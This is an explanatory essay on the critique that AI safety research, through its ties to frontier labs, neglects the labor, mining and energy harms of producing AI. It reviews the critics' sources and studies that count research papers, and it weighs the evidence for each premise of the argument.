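# The claim that AI safety's ties to frontier labs hide the labor and environmental costs of producing AI

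## AI safety, AI ethics and the costs of producing AI

AI safety and AI ethics are research communities that study the harms of artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers mainly study advanced systems that pursue unintended goals, are misused or escape human control. AI ethics researchers mainly study discrimination, accountability, power and other social harms. Some scholars in AI ethics and neighboring fields accuse AI safety of neglecting the harm that producing AI does to miners, data labelers and people who live near power plants and data centers. They attribute this neglect to the jobs, money and shared outlook that tie safety researchers to the companies building the most capable systems.

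### Production harm and behavior harm

Production harm comes from making and running an AI system, regardless of what the system does. Examples include underpaid or traumatic labeling work and the damage from mining or from heavy use of energy and water. Behavior harm comes from what a finished system does or what someone does with it, such as a hiring tool that favors men, a fraud, a cyberattack, or a system that acts against its operators. A harm counts as production harm if it would remain even if the finished system never gave a harmful answer and nobody ever misused it.

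These terms are not standard. The nearest published distinction is in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of risks for people who write technical standards. An appendix separates "direct harm domains", which cover the outputs and actions of AI systems, from "negative externality domains", which cover acquiring and using the resources that AI runs on. The second category is broader than production harm because it includes social inequality and conflict between states. It is also narrower, because exploited labor appears only under hardware manufacturing and there is no entry for the people who label data.

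Some cases can look like either production harm or behavior harm. Companies pay people to read and tag descriptions of violence so that a model can learn not to produce them. If this work traumatizes a worker, that is a production harm, because the worker would be injured even if the finished product turned out to be harmless. This is true even though the job exists to prevent behavior harm, and even if another model wrote the text.

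When a model takes over a translator's job, the loss is a behavior harm because it comes from what the finished system can do. The same person can suffer both production and behavior harms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, covers low wages and unpaid training time, which are production harms. It also covers the training of AI to automate jobs, and any resulting job loss would be a behavior harm.

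Exhaust from the gas turbines that power a data center is a production harm, whether the data center is training a system or answering the public's questions, because running a system counts as part of producing it. If an oil company uses AI to extract more oil, however, the extra emissions come from the use of the system and count as behavior harm. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report from the German Informatics Society, similarly separates the direct footprint of hardware and data centers from "systemic" risks, which arise as whole industries build AI into their operations. Oil and gas is one of its case studies.

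### How a large model is made

Researchers and reporters have described each stage of producing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. But no public record covers the whole process, from mining to the finished chatbot, for a single model.

Producing AI requires mining metals for servers. An ordinary data-center server weighs about 16 kilograms and contains about 1.4 kilograms of aluminum, 1 kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin and a fraction of a gram of tantalum, according to figures that Schön and colleagues collect. AI servers need more copper and aluminum. The people who live near the mines and refineries bear much of the harm. In the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung, studies link tin mining to dying coral reefs and poorer water quality. Around Baotou, the center of China's rare-earth industry, researchers found raised levels of rare earths in the air downwind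 of the waste dumps.

In late January 2026, several coltan mines collapsed at Rubaya, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jones (2026), in *DRC*, a news report for the German broadcaster DW, wrote that the rebel authorities who control the area counted at least 200 dead, including miners, children and market women. No outside agency had been able to verify the toll. Coltan is the ore of tantalum, and the Rubaya region supplies more than 15 percent of the world's supply. Argus Media (2026), a commodity news service, noted that manufacturers use tantalum in capacitors and semiconductors, but also in phones and aircraft engines. AI therefore accounts for only part of the demand for tantalum, as it does for most of the other minerals used in AI hardware. Chip factories use hundreds of chemicals and large volumes of very pure water to turn silicon into processors, and they discharge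 toxic wastewater.

Developers gather data mostly by copying text, images and video from the internet. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) mentions one public collection of more than 240 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The people who wrote this text rarely have a say in its use or get paid for it. Developers also commission new material. For one video dataset, 923 participants in 74 places filmed 3,670 hours from their own point of view.

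Data work is paid human labor that collects, labels, rates or filters the data used to train and test AI. Raw data is of limited use without it. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a model meant to write autopsy reports, which learns from material that human workers must first sort and annotate. Other workers compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model toward the answers they preferred. Others try to provoke a model into harmful output, which is called red teaming. Workers in Kenya labeled text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

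Kenya is one of the main centers of this work. In December 2025 Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers there. Of these, 89 had seen graphic content on the job, and 60 saw it every day. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Workers who saw more graphic material did not earn more. The researchers recruited through a messaging channel that a data workers' collective runs, so the respondents may be more experienced, or more aggrieved, than the average worker. The survey is therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

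Data workers' conditions differ from country to country. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) compares Argentina and Madagascar, which both export minerals and data work. Many data workers in Argentina are university-educated men who have a main job elsewhere and label data in the evening to earn dollars. In Madagascar, which sells data work mostly to French companies, three quarters of the workers have a higher-education degree, yet pay is so low relative to the capital's cost of living that many still live with their parents. Tubaro concludes that local employers in Argentina and families in Madagascar bear costs that the AI industry should bear.

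Data work is also done in richer countries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a newer workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, includes contributors in France and Germany as well as Venezuela, Syria and Brazil.

The next stage is training, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to fit the model to the data. Supplying the power burdens people who live nearby. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), trains at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 2. The electricity grid could not supply it fast enough, so the company installed portable gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that regulators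 had counted 69 turbines by July 2026. Their capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. Taylor Logsdon and her husband live nearby, and their children say the noise keeps them awake at night. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she told Gaffney that she did not think the family could afford to move.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) sued xAI in April 2026 over its gas turbines in Mississippi. It says that at least 27 turbines then stood on the site and that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The company responds that Mississippi's regulator had told it that turbines on trailers needed no air permit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the end of October a federal judge ruled that the turbines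 are not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed. The ruling does not establish how much pollution the neighbors have breathed.

Everyday use is the longest stage. A single answer takes far less computing than training does, but people ask chatbots billions of questions every day, and Schön and colleagues report that experts increasingly regard use as the larger part of the operating footprint. The burden falls on places with many data centers. Tubaro notes that data centers of all kinds take about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity supply. Some data centers elsewhere draw water in dry regions. Workers also check a model's output and sometimes quietly do tasks the system can't handle. Worn-out hardware becomes electronic waste, most of which goes undocumented.

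Tubaro generally describes the harms of AI production as shifting from rich countries to poorer ones. This description fits the mines and much of the data work, but it fits Southaven and American data workers poorly. Distance alone therefore cannot explain why someone in California might fail to notice these harms.

### The two research communities

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned this concern into an engineering agenda. The problems included how to stop a system from doing damage as a side effect of its task or gaming the measure of its success, and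 how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, was an early backer of the field. AI safety now also covers misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Safety researchers publish at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, on company websites, and on internet forums such as LessWrong. Many work at the companies that build the most capable models. Others work at universities, at small nonprofits, and at government institutes that test models.

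AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Attard-Frost and Widder's *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) defines it as a field that seeks "values, principles, and methods" to guide how people put AI into practice. Safety researchers tend to ask whether a system does what its designers want, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose wishes the design serves. The field has its own conferences, notably the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where Wilson and colleagues presented their Kenyan survey. Its members work at universities, advocacy groups, independent institutes and technology companies. Timnit Gebru, for example, co-led Google's ethical AI team before founding the Distributed AI Research Institute.

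Concern with the harms of producing AI is strong in one part of AI ethics, and researchers there have had to argue for it. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru argue that researchers in ethical AI have mostly worked on removing bias from data and on transparency and fairness, and they want labor exploitation at the center instead. Attard-Frost and Widder likewise urge their colleagues to consider minerals, energy, water and labor.

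The two communities also overlap. Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers who published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 by the keywords in their papers. Among those with at least two papers, 27 percent used only safety terms, 22 percent used only ethics terms, and 51 percent used both. Yet 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. The 51 percent figure probably overstates the overlap, because a single term from the other list was enough to count a researcher as using both. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

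We cannot infer from keywords what people call themselves, and many reject both labels. A specialist in attacks on machine-learning systems may identify with computer security, and a sociologist who interviews data workers may identify with labor studies. Some avoid "safety" because they associate it with stories about extinction, and others avoid "ethics" because companies have used the word to improve their image.

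### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI now qualifies too. The word "lab" reflects these companies' origins in research, but it is slightly misleading because they sell products to millions of people.

These companies employ safety researchers partly out of conviction. Founders of all three of the usual examples said early on that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and former OpenAI employees set up Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. The companies also need products they can sell, and a language model fresh from its initial training is hard to sell because it continues whatever text it receives, possibly with abuse or dangerous instructions. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much to develop the remedy, which is training on human ratings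 and depends on data work. Companies also need specialists to meet regulations. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* explains that European Union law reserves its stronger safety requirements for developers whose models pose what the law calls "systemic risk".

Frontier labs attract AI safety researchers because they pay well and have the computing power that large experiments need. They also control access to their unreleased models, so a researcher who wants to study the newest systems must usually work for a lab or get its permission.

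## What the critics claim

Few critics make the whole argument in one place. Some describe who funds and employs safety researchers, others describe what AI production does to workers and water supplies, and readers often have to connect the two themselves.

### Money and research priorities

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay for Wired, Gebru (2022) argued that "research priorities follow the funding" and that a few billionaires had steered AI research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's. The essay appeared in November 2022, shortly after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest funders. Anthropic had raised $704 million the year before, mostly from donors in the movement. A safety workshop at the NeurIPS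 conference, with a Bankman-Fried charity as its advertised sponsor, offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, more than Gebru had seen in any academic discipline. Effective altruists also paid for recruiting on university campuses.

Gebru's essay explicitly connects money to research but says little about the harms of producing AI. Most of its examples are harms from how AI behaves, such as hateful text, disinformation, stereotypes and child pornography. The exception is her complaint that Stability AI, a maker of image generators, took artists' work without consent. The essay does not mention data workers, energy or water. It accuses the money behind safety research of helping to start a race to build harmful products, rather than accusing the research of silence. Her paper with Williams and Miceli discusses exploited labor, but it criticizes ethical AI.

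A similar complaint followed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded formally on March 31. Mitchell had already said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted priorities and a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

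Mitchell's remark is about whose interests a set of priorities serves. She did not say donors had chosen the priorities or single out the harm done by producing AI. FLI is also an awkward example of dependence on frontier labs, because it was asking them to stop work. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI but left on poor terms in 2018.

### An outlook that suits the industry

Other critics put more weight on what safety researchers believe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticize longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They single out an essay by two of its proponents, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, on preparing for a very rapid advance in AI. The essay never mentions environmental damage from the energy such an advance would use, although that damage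 is itself a long-term problem.

The critics write that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models or investor ...". Profits are safe if a superintelligent system remains under control, and they no longer matter if it escapes and kills everyone. Neither possibility costs a company anything today, whereas a limit on energy use would. A company can therefore appear responsible by paying for safety research while avoiding answering for more immediate damage.

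Müller and Spielkamp make nearly the whole claim about the environment. They name funding and a shared outlook, identify a harm from producing AI that longtermists leave out, and suggest why the omission is convenient. They don't make the same argument about labor, and mention data workers' conditions only as a subject of AlgorithmWatch's own journalism. Their evidence of omission is one essay, which can't show what a whole research community leaves out.

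Müller and Spielkamp also differ from Gebru on cause and effect. They say that longtermism and effective altruism attract powerful supporters and large resources because these ideas fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this account, the ideas come before the money. That would be a selection effect, a pattern produced by who gets hired or funded, without anyone changing their views. Müller and Spielkamp also offer an explanation that doesn't involve money. Longtermists often rank problems by expected value, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Even a 1 percent chance of losing a practically endless future then outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. Someone who accepted that arithmetic would neglect data workers even without receiving money from any company.

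Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, are blunter in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Walters's review, *The ouroboros of hype* (2025), quotes their remark that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" should be building political will to decarbonize. "Instead what we see is a mad dash towards ever-larger models", with rising energy use. But it is the companies that are making this dash, so the remark counts against safety researchers only if they belong to the same camp, which is part of what the critics need to show. The book also describes overworked and traumatized data workers, in a passage about executives who threaten to replace their staff with AI. A net.wars review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), summarizes the book as arguing that "doomers", who fear AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to bring abundance,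 are two sides of the same coin and both ignore present harms.

Money comes up more directly in Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had organized. Hanna complains that Sanders mentions data centers and labor only in asides. Bender says that anyone who followed the money would see that neither effective altruists nor their opponents on the "tech right" represent most people's interests. To explain why progressives in Washington ally themselves with effective altruists, their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, points to the movement's spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Nobody in the exchange addresses the separate question of why safety researchers choose the topics they do.

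### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao covers more of this material than the other critics do. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews and compares AI companies to colonial empires that seize resources and exploit labor. She discussed both the labor and the environmental harms of producing AI with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*. In Kenya she met Mophat Okinyi, who had a quota of 15,000 items a month sorting sexual content for an OpenAI filter. His marriage broke down as the work damaged him. Okinyi also co-wrote the survey of Kenyan data workers by Wilson and colleagues. In Chile she met activists fighting a Google data center that would have drawn on a rare public source of drinking water during a drought.

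Hao's discussion of AI safety in *Gods and Demons* (2025), the book's tenth chapter, covers all three kinds of ties. Funding for safety research from effective altruist sources rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums urged members to take jobs at the major labs, especially those that seemed to need watchdogs. She writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and dated among themselves. New recruits were "drawn in by the financial incentive or by ideology", but she does not say which mattered more.

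Hao's chapter does not mention data workers or water. She comes closest to connecting AI safety's ties to the labs with neglect in her opening description of San Francisco, where well-paid technology workers walk past homeless people and learn not to see them. She says effective altruism found its most loyal audience "in this context". A reader could extend the point to workers in Nairobi, who are out of San Francisco's sight entirely, but Hao does not do so herself.

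The same chapter contains evidence that people who work for a lab are not always loyal to its managers. Safety-minded employees were among the harshest critics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and many felt that the company had turned their work against their values. This doesn't show whether they cared about data workers, since they could oppose management over catastrophic risk and still overlook the same labor problems it did.

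Some summaries of Hao's argument draw the link more firmly. Bianet's introduction to an interview with her says that stories of utopia and apocalypse serve to mask the industry's environmental damage and exploitation of labor. Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* lists the exploitation of data workers alongside the claim that industry funds most AI researchers. A speaker in the podcast episode *Boomers, Doomers, and the New Empire* says that companies hire leading academics and then censor anything they write that criticizes the companies for "how they treat the environment".

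The podcast remark ties employment directly to silence about a harm of producing AI, but it is about AI researchers in general. Also, a company can censor only people who have something critical to say, as Gebru did in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says Google fired her and Mitchell over it. If safety researchers never try to write about energy or data work, censorship cannot be the whole reason for their silence.

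Some sources state only the background facts. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that corporate labs' dominance of machine-learning conferences bends research toward industry's interests, but its argument is about AI research as a whole. Salon (2024) observed that many people who feared that AGI would kill everyone went to work for the leading AI companies, a claim that describes the ties but not their effects.

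### Statements from 2026

The sociologist Janet Vertesi and three co-authors presented a broader theory at the FAccT conference in June 2026. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes "decoys", debates that seem to hold AI companies to account while drawing attention away from how the companies gather wealth and power. Safety is one of the paper's five decoys. The paper argues that companies sponsor safety conferences and technical research to reassure the public, and that talk of existential risk helps to promote tools that damage the environment and harm vulnerable people. It also cites Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI.

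The account names funding and shared belief, and it includes environmental damage, but it does not depend on safety researchers' ties to labs. Under this account, a decoy is misdirection whether or not anyone intends it, and well-meaning critics of AI create some decoys themselves, such as efforts to involve affected communities in the design of AI. A researcher with no connection to any lab could therefore keep the safety decoy going just by finding the subject interesting.

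In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro make an argument with nearly the same structure about a different harm. They say that AI safety's exclusion of anti-Black racism is "not an accident" and follows from the community's intellectual roots and goals. For this claim they rely on Gebru and Torres, and on Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety as a close-knit research culture. They add that AI safety gained its standing partly through "monetary influence". They mention ecological crises in passing, as another subject that AI safety leaves to ethics.

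Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify the abstracts of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They acknowledge that their definitions lowered this number by putting most work on social bias in the ethics category. The count is good evidence of how rarely safety papers mention race. It can't show whether the reason is the field's intellectual roots, its funding or a division of labor with ethics, because all of these would produce the same low number.

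### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Production harms are serious.
2. AI safety research says little about them.
3. AI safety researchers have ties to frontier labs through employment, funding or shared beliefs.
4. These ties explain why safety research says so little.
5. The silence is therefore no evidence that production harms are minor.

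The claim that production harms are serious is a moral judgment based on facts. Surveys of pay and trauma provide the facts, but someone still has to decide how much a worker's distress or a town's lost water matters. The argument requires only that these harms be bad enough to deserve attention, even if they are not comparable to human extinction.

Researchers can check how much safety research covers these harms by reading and counting papers. Calling the amount "little" requires a comparison, such as the attention that other AI researchers give to the same harms. Critics who think safety researchers are at fault also need a moral premise, that the field ought to address these harms. Nobody blames heart surgeons for publishing little on road accidents, because nobody expects them to study the subject. Some critics draw the premise from the field's own name and ambitions. Silva and Oduro,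 for example, object that a field claiming to protect humanity leaves out harms to Black communities.

That ties exist is also a descriptive claim. It is easy to establish for an Anthropic employee and harder for a university researcher with one foundation grant. Shared belief is the most troublesome of the three kinds of tie. Suppose a researcher ignores water use because she thinks extinction matters far more, and many people at frontier labs agree with her. If that agreement counts as a tie, "ties" explain her choice almost automatically, but the explanation is the same one she would give herself. For shared belief to add anything to that explanation, critics have to show that she holds the belief because of her position or social circle, and would probably have dropped it or never adopted it elsewhere.

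The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is causal. It implies that if the ties disappeared and everything else stayed the same, safety researchers would write more about production harm. The field could have ties to labs and be quiet about production harm for unrelated reasons, so showing that both are true does not establish the premise. The critics also have different mechanisms in mind. An employer might forbid a topic, a funder might prefer applicants with other interests, or a researcher might slowly absorb colleagues' views. Gebru's remark that priorities follow funding fits more than one of these.

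The conclusion is about evidence. Silence suggests that a harm is minor only if researchers would be more likely to stay silent about a minor harm than about a serious one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(silence | harm is minor) / P(silence | harm is serious).

In an example with invented numbers, a field without ties stays silent about a minor harm 90 percent of the time and about a serious one 30 percent of the time. Silence is then three times as likely when the harm is minor, so someone who began with even odds should move to a 75 percent chance that the harm is minor. If ties raise the rate of silence about serious harms to 90 percent as well, silence is equally likely in both cases, and that person should stay at even odds.

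Even then, critics need separate evidence from mines, data centers and labeling offices that production harms are serious, because that is the argument's first premise rather than its conclusion. The argument rebuts the reasoning that safety experts would have said something if water use or data work were a real problem.

That answer could also work without the premise that ties to labs cause the silence. If safety researchers simply leave the harms of producing AI to other fields, they will be silent about those harms however serious they are, so their silence still proves nothing about how bad the harms are. The critics would then be wrong about the cause of the silence, and would have to drop the accusation that safety researchers' connections have compromised them.

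### Strong and weak versions

The claim has a strong version, in which the ties are the main cause of the silence and most of it would end without them, and a weak version, in which they are one cause among several. Gebru's sentence about funding sounds like the strong version, although she applies it to other harms. Müller and Spielkamp are closer to the weak version, because they blame expected-value calculations themselves as well as their convenience for business.

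The strong version is easier to test. If it is true, safety researchers with few ties to frontier labs should write far more about the harms of producing AI than lab employees do. The weak version implies only some difference, which could be too small to detect, so failing to find one would be little evidence against it.

The weak version also supports a weaker conclusion. In the invented example, suppose ties raise the silence about serious harms from 30 percent to 45 percent. The ratio falls to 2, so silence is still evidence that the harm is minor, but weaker evidence than before. A defender of the weak version who wants to conclude that silence is no evidence at all has to add that the other causes of silence, such as a division of labor between fields, also operate regardless of how serious the harm is.

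### The distraction charge

Critics often make a separate accusation alongside this one, that talk of catastrophic risk distracts the public and politicians from present harms. Bender and Hanna make it in the title of their 2023 *Scientific American* article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", which opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

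In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) applies the charge to company executives. Tobacco companies, he writes, resisted regulation by asking for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies point to future dangers that make present harm look small. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the wording of an open letter on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published in May, and some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The order of events fits his account but does not show that the letter changed her mind. His list of neglected problems covers discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes, but not data work or energy.

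The distraction charge is about how safety talk affects its audience, while the claim about ties is about why researchers choose their subjects. Either can be true without the other. A philosopher with no ties to any lab might draw a minister's attention away from data workers. A lab employee might avoid writing about data workers to protect her job, yet have no readers to distract. Evidence about news coverage and legislation is relevant to the distraction charge, but it can't show why safety researchers publish so little about mines, power plants or labeling offices, if they do publish little.

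## How far AI safety research is silent on labor and the environment

Critics who say AI safety is silent about the harms of producing AI could mean several things. A researcher might never have thought about the people who label training data. She might mention them in an introduction and then study something else, or argue openly that other problems deserve her time. She might also test models with methods that could never show how a company treated its workers. Each kind of silence takes different evidence to establish, and some reflect much worse on her than others.

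### Four kinds of silence

A paper omits a harm if it never mentions it. Omission is fairly easy to check, because a search for words such as "annotator" or "carbon" would find most papers that do mention labor or environmental harms. Interpreting an omission is hard because authors seldom explain why they left a subject out.

A passing mention brings up a harm without investigating it. A paper on training chatbots might note that human raters read disturbing text and cite someone else's interviews with them before describing its own experiment. A word search would count this paper as evidence against the critics, although it contains nothing new about the raters.

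Some researchers give a harm low priority and say why. Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". His reasoning would also apply to data work and energy, though he was not talking about them. Calling this silence is a stretch, since he took the position in public and anyone can dispute it.

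Finally, a researcher's methods may be unable to detect a harm. Safety researchers often run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The model gets the same score whether the workers who labeled its data earned $2 an hour or $20, and whether its electricity came from a dam or a gas turbine. A researcher who relies only on such tests can honestly report finding no sign of harm to workers or the environment.

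Sociologists have a related term, "undone science", which Scott Frickel and colleagues developed in a 2010 article. It refers to research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though social movements or civil-society groups consider it worth doing, typically because no group with power over research agendas wants it. Critics who apply the term to AI safety therefore have to show that people outside the field want the research and that those who set the agenda have little interest in it. A low count of papers is not evidence enough for either claim. Researchers outside AI safety do study data work and energy use, so much of this research is missing only within AI safety.

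### Two studies of research papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at two conferences, FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organizations and some individual researchers. The organizations included OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

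The two authors listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks. None of the 56 safety risks concerns labor conditions or the environment, so a coder using only that list could not have recorded a safety paper as addressing either. To compare the fields, the same author also coded all the papers with both lists at once, so a safety paper could be assigned an ethics risk.

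Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that climate and environmental inequity was among the risks that only or almost only ethics papers addressed. They also concluded that ethics researchers cover AI's current and near-term effects on labor conditions and the environment "in much more detail", although few ethics papers focus on these effects. Safety researchers were more interested in what the world would look like after AGI. The article describes seven concerns that the fields share, including interpretability, poor benchmarks, weak governance and opaque training data, but not labor or the environment. The article gives no figure for how many safety papers dealt with harm from producing AI, so the number could be zero or a handful.

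Silva and Oduro covered many more papers in less depth. They analyzed 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics and society. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They then used a newer version of the model to check the papers marked as safety or ethics and code them in detail. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

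Only 246 of the safety abstracts, or 11.3 percent, mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of the ethics abstracts. The safety percentage hardly changed as the field grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. When a different company's model recoded a sample, its coding for harm to people matched the original in 85 percent of cases. One of the authors reviewed the 32 mismatches and judged the original coding correct in 25.

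The coding rules make the gap look larger than some readers would expect. A single sentence about harm to people was enough to count, but a mention of catastrophic risk alone was not. An abstract warning that AI could kill everyone would therefore be coded as not mentioning harm to people. This rule suits a study of whose injuries researchers name, but it means the 11.3 percent figure can't measure how much safety researchers worry about human welfare.

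An abstract about traumatized data labelers would mention harm to people, so at most about 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts could be about them. The true number is probably far smaller, because the usual words for harm in these abstracts, such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", describe what a model does or what users do to it. This count doesn't limit how many abstracts could be about energy or water, since an abstract can discuss a data center's electricity use without mentioning people.

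### What the categories leave out

Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one class, and their definition of ethics includes "the unjust distribution of burdens". A paper on underpaid labelers would probably count as ethics even if a safety team at Anthropic had written it. The ethics papers have headings for labor and data work and for environmental impact, but the 19 headings for safety papers include neither. The sorting therefore explains part of the absence of these topics from the safety papers, as it does for race. For race, Silva and Oduro added measures that did not depend on the class labels. They did not do this for labor or the environment, which were not their subject.

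Silva and Oduro also define safety narrowly. They compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent that way, and they treated most of the others as work on reliability or general machine learning.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer strand that brings social science into the field, because the term had no settled meaning. But it is a likely place to find any discussion of labor or energy by safety researchers. They also excluded blog posts, so their study misses most of the argument on forums such as LessWrong. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops and company reports as well.

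Both studies used only titles and abstracts, so they are good evidence that safety researchers seldom study production harm but weak evidence that they never mention it. Researchers who investigated raters' working conditions would almost certainly say so in the abstract, because that is where they describe their main contribution. Details such as what the raters earned or how much computing an experiment used usually appear in the body or an appendix, if at all.

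Production harm is one of several subjects that seldom appear in these abstracts. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, on the four topics closest to the field's public warnings: scheming by AI systems, controlling systems that may be hostile, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons. Work on interpretability, on attacking models to find weaknesses, and on training them to behave well made up 72 percent. More than a third of safety abstracts did not describe any harm.

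Machine-learning conference papers rarely discuss the labor and environmental harms of producing AI, but they rarely discuss biological weapons either. These conferences mostly publish technical methods, which is a simpler explanation than researchers avoiding a subject to protect the labs. The comparison is limited, because safety researchers write about catastrophic risks at length in preprints, policy reports and company documents. If they also covered labor and environmental harms there, the gap in conference papers would hardly matter.

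### Methods that miss production harm

Silva and Oduro's strongest numbers are about research methods. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and 38 percent examined the inner workings of models. About 1 percent included a study of people, 0.8 percent drew on systems in actual use, and 0.4 percent audited a system. Most ethics papers also used automated metrics, but about a tenth included a study of people.

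Researchers documented low pay and trauma among Kenyan data workers by asking the workers. Someone who only tests finished models could not have found this out, however sympathetic they were. Detecting pollution around a power plant likewise requires measuring the air or people's health.

AI evaluations don't have to leave out labor. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) says that a model evaluation can cover data and content moderation labor, including who the annotators are and what conditions they work in. It recommends existing standards, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Evaluators would therefore not need to invent a method, but they would need access to contractors and their staff, which companies may refuse.

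Safety researchers could still have chosen their methods for reasons unrelated to their ties to frontier labs. Most trained in computer science, and many study how models behave, which benchmarks can measure. These methods explain why researchers would not come across the labor and environmental harms of producing AI in their ordinary work, but not why so few have deliberately looked for them.

### The International AI Safety Report

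The closest thing to an official account of the field is a series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk, chairs the series. More than 100 experts contribute, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), stated that it did not aim to assess every possible effect of AI on society.

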